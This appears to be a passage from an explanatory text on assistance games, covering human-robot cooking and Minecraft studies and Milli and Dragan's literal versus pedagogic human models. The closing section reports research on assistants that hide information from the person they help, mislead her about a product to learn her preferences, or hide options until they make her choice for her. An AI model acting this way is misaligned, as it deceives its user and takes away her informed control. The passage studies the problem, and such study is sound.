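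Malik and colleagues repeated the test with more kinds of error. Some humans chose a random action 1% or 10% of the time, and others were biased towards waiting because they got an extra reward of 0.25 each time they waited. Pairs again did much better when the human was pedagogic, and her mistakes then did less harm.

### Testing with people

Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study with 12 people, who played a two-round version of the game with two virtual robots. One robot followed the joint solution, and the other expected the person to act as if alone. Each person played once with each robot at each number of recipes from two to five.

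The joint-solution robot's advantage across all games was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The robot did clearly better with five recipes, though that result comes from only 12 games per robot, and there was no difference with two, three or four recipes. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the joint-solution robot, and nine found it easier to work with.

These preferences are hard to interpret because the participants knew which robot was which. The researchers described one as a "student" that expected teaching and the other as an "observer" that would learn by watching, which may have influenced both the ratings and how people played. Many participants still said they behaved similarly with both robots, and one said she chose ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. This is some evidence that people teach without much prompting, but the participants were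 all aged 18 to 25, and ten had a technical background.

Laidlaw and colleagues ran a more careful study of their Minecraft assistant with 16 people. Each participant built the same house five times, first for practice, then once alone, once with AssistanceZero, once with an assistant trained by imitation, and once with an expert human player. The order of these last four varied so that growing familiarity with the house wouldn't favour one condition, and participants didn't know which assistant they had.

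Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. The 90% confidence intervals extend 0.3 to 0.5 points either side of these averages. People also needed significantly fewer place and break actions with AssistanceZero than they did alone, and they were impressed that it learned from corrections.

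The imitation-trained assistant learned first from 10,000 simulated games and then from nine recorded games in which an expert helped someone build. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of training settings for it, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain its low rating. But it learned from only nine recorded games, and more might narrow the gap.

The simulations had predicted which of the two assistants would do better. With the human model that Laidlaw and colleagues finally chose, the simulated human took 245 place and break actions when working alone, 241 with the imitation-trained assistant and 179 with AssistanceZero.

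### Comparing predictions with recorded actions

To choose that model, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 games played by five people, with an expert assistant in half of the games. They compared eight models of the human on these recordings using cross entropy, the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the action the person took. A lower cross entropy is better. They also had each model build 1,000 houses alone to see whether it worked at a human pace.

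| Human model | Cross entropy, person alone | Cross entropy, with assistant | House built after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation, solo games | 2.11 | 2.15 | 30% | 58% |
| Imitation, assisted games | 2.13 | 2.06 | 40% | 71% |
| Imitation, all games | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, solo games | 2.18 | 2.37 | 66% | 82% |
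| piKL, assisted games | 2.25 | 2.29 | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, all games | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | – | 80% | 95% |

Laidlaw and colleagues used PPO and AlphaZero, another reinforcement learning algorithm, to train simulated humans to build as well as possible. Both models predicted people badly. With natural logarithms, the PPO model's cross entropy of 12.23 means that it typically gave the person's action a probability of about 1 in 200,000. Guessing uniformly among 20,000 actions would do better, with a cross entropy of 9.9.

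One reason is that the models build faster than people. After three minutes, the two models had built about 80% of the house and people had built 25%. Another likely reason is that the blocks can be placed in many equally good orders. A model that has converged on one order assigns almost no probability to the others, although a person may well choose one of them.

The imitation models learned to predict a person's next action from the recordings. They predicted single actions well but built too slowly, because small mistakes led to situations that the recordings didn't cover, where the models made more mistakes. They worked better with memory of earlier actions, which may help them infer how skilled a player is. Removing the recurrent layers from the model trained on all games worsened its score on people building alone from 1.89 to 2.13.

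piKL combines imitation with search. It runs a tree search for actions that earn a high reward, and the imitation model's probabilities guide which actions the search tries. A constant c in the search score controls the balance, with larger values keeping the choice closer to the imitation model. With c at 10, the simulated human built slightly faster than real people, but its cross entropy rose to 2.28 on solo games. With c at 50, the cross entropy fell to 1.91, but the simulated human had built only 65% of the house after ten minutes. Laidlaw and colleagues chose 30, which gave the figures in the table.

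The search leaves most actions untried and gives them zero probability. If a person took one of these actions, the cross entropy would be infinite, and a robot using the same probabilities in Bayes' rule could rule out the true goal. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore used a formula that approximates the result of an endless search and gives every action some probability.

They then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight, as Malik and colleagues had done with the cooking robots. Assistants trained with piKL humans did best overall, and those trained with PPO or AlphaZero humans did worst. The imitation model trained on all games had the lowest cross entropy, so choosing a model by this score alone would have produced a less helpful assistant.

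Milli and Dragan (2019) prove in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that a model can be better at predicting actions but worse for inferring goals, which is another reason not to rely on prediction scores. In cooking terms, their example has nine recorded actions. People who wanted a sandwich waited twice and prepared bread once. People who wanted soup prepared bread twice and tomatoes four times.

Model A has the right frequencies for both recipes. Model B has them right for a sandwich but swaps them for soup, predicting bread two thirds of the time and tomatoes one third. Model A gives the recorded actions four times the probability that Model B does. But under both models, waiting always means a sandwich and tomatoes always mean soup, so they lead to different inferences only about the three people who prepared bread. If the robot starts with a belief of 1/2 in each recipe, Model A leaves it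 there after bread, while Model B raises the belief in soup to 2/3. Soup was the goal in two of these three cases, so Model B gives the true goals the higher probability, 4/27 compared with 1/8. (The paper prints 8/81 instead of 4/27, which would reverse the result.)

In this example, Model B's mistake happens to correct a wrong prior. Six of the nine people wanted soup, and if the robot had started with a belief of 2/3 in soup, Model A would have been better at both tasks. But even with the right prior, an imperfect model can score well by predicting habits unrelated to the goal. If the modeller knows what each recorded person wanted, it is safer to also run the robot's inference on the recordings and count how often it finds the right goal.

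### Whether to assume that the human is teaching

Milli and Dragan's main argument is about which of two mistakes is safer. Their literal human acts as though she were alone, and their pedagogic human teaches a literal robot. They prove that in any cooperative game the average payoffs of the four pairs have this order, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. pedagogic human, pragmatic robot
2. pedagogic human, literal robot
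3. literal human, literal robot
4. literal human, pragmatic robot

The proof makes two assumptions. The first is that each robot is a best response to the human it expects. A pedagogic human therefore does at least as well with a robot that expects a pedagogic human as with the literal robot, which expects a literal human. Likewise, a literal human does at least as well with the literal robot as with the other one. The second assumption is that the pedagogic human does no worse with the literal robot than the literal human does. Together, these imply that a robot that wrongly expects a literal human never scores lower than one that wrongly expects a pedagogic human.

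But this order doesn't determine which robot to build. In the earlier block-game example, the four pairs succeed 100%, 80%, 80% and 60% of the time. Choosing the wrong robot lowers the success rate by 20 percentage points with either human. The pragmatic robot therefore does better on average than the literal robot if more than half of the users teach, and worse if fewer than half do.

Milli and Dragan tested the two robots on recordings of 60 online participants. Each participant crossed a grid to a goal worth 10 points. The other tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or subtracted 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. One group earned money only for their own points. The other group also earned money for the points of a learner, who would see their route and then cross a different grid. The robots had to infer from each route which colours were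 safe.

Even when people were trying to teach, the literal robot was slightly more accurate than the pragmatic one, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The pragmatic robot did worst with people who weren't trying to teach. In simulations where the humans behaved exactly as the models assumed, the pragmatic robot did better with teachers than the literal one, so its problem was that real teachers didn't match its model.

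One explanation is that some people in the teaching group weren't teaching. The pedagogic model fit only 70% of them better than the literal model did, while the literal model fit 90% of the other group better. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% of people taught, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, and the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pragmatic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so people must also have differed from the model in other ways. A model that mixed the two kinds of behaviour predicted people's actions much better, but using it didn't make the pragmatic robot more accurate.

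These participants never saw how the person they were teaching reacted. In an assistance game, the human sees what the robot does next and can change her approach, so the results may not carry over fully.

Lazarski and Fisac respond to this concern by arguing that pragmatic robots give people more control. They expect the benefit "regardless of modeling accuracy" and add that it reduces the known tendency of literal robots to be overconfident about a person's goal. Milli and Dragan measure how often the robot guesses right, while Lazarski and Fisac care about whether a person can get what she wants at all. In the block game, for example, the literal robot usually guesses right, but a person who wants the wide shape can never get it.

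This control becomes more useful as people gain experience with the robot. Suppose a literal human plays the block game repeatedly, with a new goal each time, and learns the pragmatic robot's code after one game. The pragmatic robot fails 0.4 times on average in the first game and never again, while the literal robot fails 0.2 times on average in every game. After three games, the pragmatic robot has fewer total failures, so it is a reasonable choice for someone who will use it every day and can see how it responds. For people who will use a robot only once, it is safer to assume they are literal unless tests show that most of them teach.

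### When the human can't see everything

So far, we have assumed that the human knows everything about the world that matters for her choice. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. In their version of the game, each player receives private observations that may reveal only part of the state, though the human still knows θ.

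The modified backup no longer works when the human can't fully observe the state, because it picks her best action separately for each state and θ. Suppose she wants soup, and a covered pot is missing only one portion of either bread or tomatoes, with equal probability. Neither player can see which is missing, and only she can add something. The modified backup picks bread in one state and tomatoes in the other, so it values the situation at 1. But because she can't tell the states apart, she has to choose the same action in both and succeeds only half the time.

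Her choice now depends on everything she has seen and done, and the planner has to choose one action for all the states consistent with that history. If the robot has also seen things she hasn't, what she infers about the world depends on the robot's policy too. The game is therefore as hard to solve as a general Dec-POMDP, unless the players share all their private information, in which case it becomes a POMDP again.

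A robot in an assistance game may have a reason to hide information from the person it is helping. Emmons and colleagues call an action observation-interfering if another action would have the same effect on the world and the reward but give the human more information. They identify three reasons a robot that shares the human's goal might take such an action.

The robot may know something it can't say directly. In one example, a person asks for a list of the available versions of some software. Only the robot knows which versions are compatible with her other programs, and it can remove versions from the list but can't send her a message. In every optimal pair of policies, it removes the incompatible versions, and she can then safely pick any that remain. If she knows that this is its policy, she learns more from the shorter list than she would from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove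 that some optimal pair involves no such interference if the robot has no private information or can tell the human everything it knows (Theorems 4.2 and 4.5).

The robot may also hide information to find out what a person wants. Suppose she has to choose between two computers that both have ordinary processors and differ only in brand. She cares much more about whether a computer has graphics processors, and the robot will later have to make that choice for her. If she picks the brand she likes, the robot doesn't learn whether she wants graphics processors. It can find out by making one of the two computers look as if it has them. This trick loses at most 1 point now and, if both preferences are equally likely, gains 5 later on average. She could signal her preference through her choice of brand if she and the robot had agreed on a code, but people are unlikely to do this. If both can send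 messages, the robot doesn't need the trick.

A robot that plans around a fixed, literal human could therefore learn to mislead her. In the original game the human sees the whole state, so a test there can't reveal this problem.

The third reason is that the human makes mistakes. Suppose one of two command options is better, by either 1 or 7 points with equal probability. A long manual lists the better option and the size of the difference, while a short summary lists only the better option. With β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational human earns 3.86 points on average after reading the manual and 3.93 after reading the summary. When she reads in the manual that the difference is only 1, she picks the worse option 27% of the time. With the summary, she expects a difference of 4 and picks the worse option less than 2% of the time.

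The length of the text plays no part in this calculation, although Emmons and colleagues suggest that a manual is easier to misread. The summary does better than the manual only because the Boltzmann model makes mistakes more likely when less is at stake. Before letting a robot withhold details for this reason, a modeller should check whether it would still withhold them under other models of human error. Messages between the players wouldn't solve the problem, because neither has private information.

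Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which a human chooses one of five products. Each product's value is the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The human sees only the first number for each product, and the assistant may see the second number for some of them. The assistant can hide products before she chooses. When it had seen none of the second numbers, hiding products only lowered the average reward. The more of them it had seen, the more products it was worth hiding, but only up to a point, because what she knows about a hidden product goes unused. When she chose almost at random (β = 0.01) and the assistant had seen two of the second numbers, the best policy was to hide four products, which made the choice for her.
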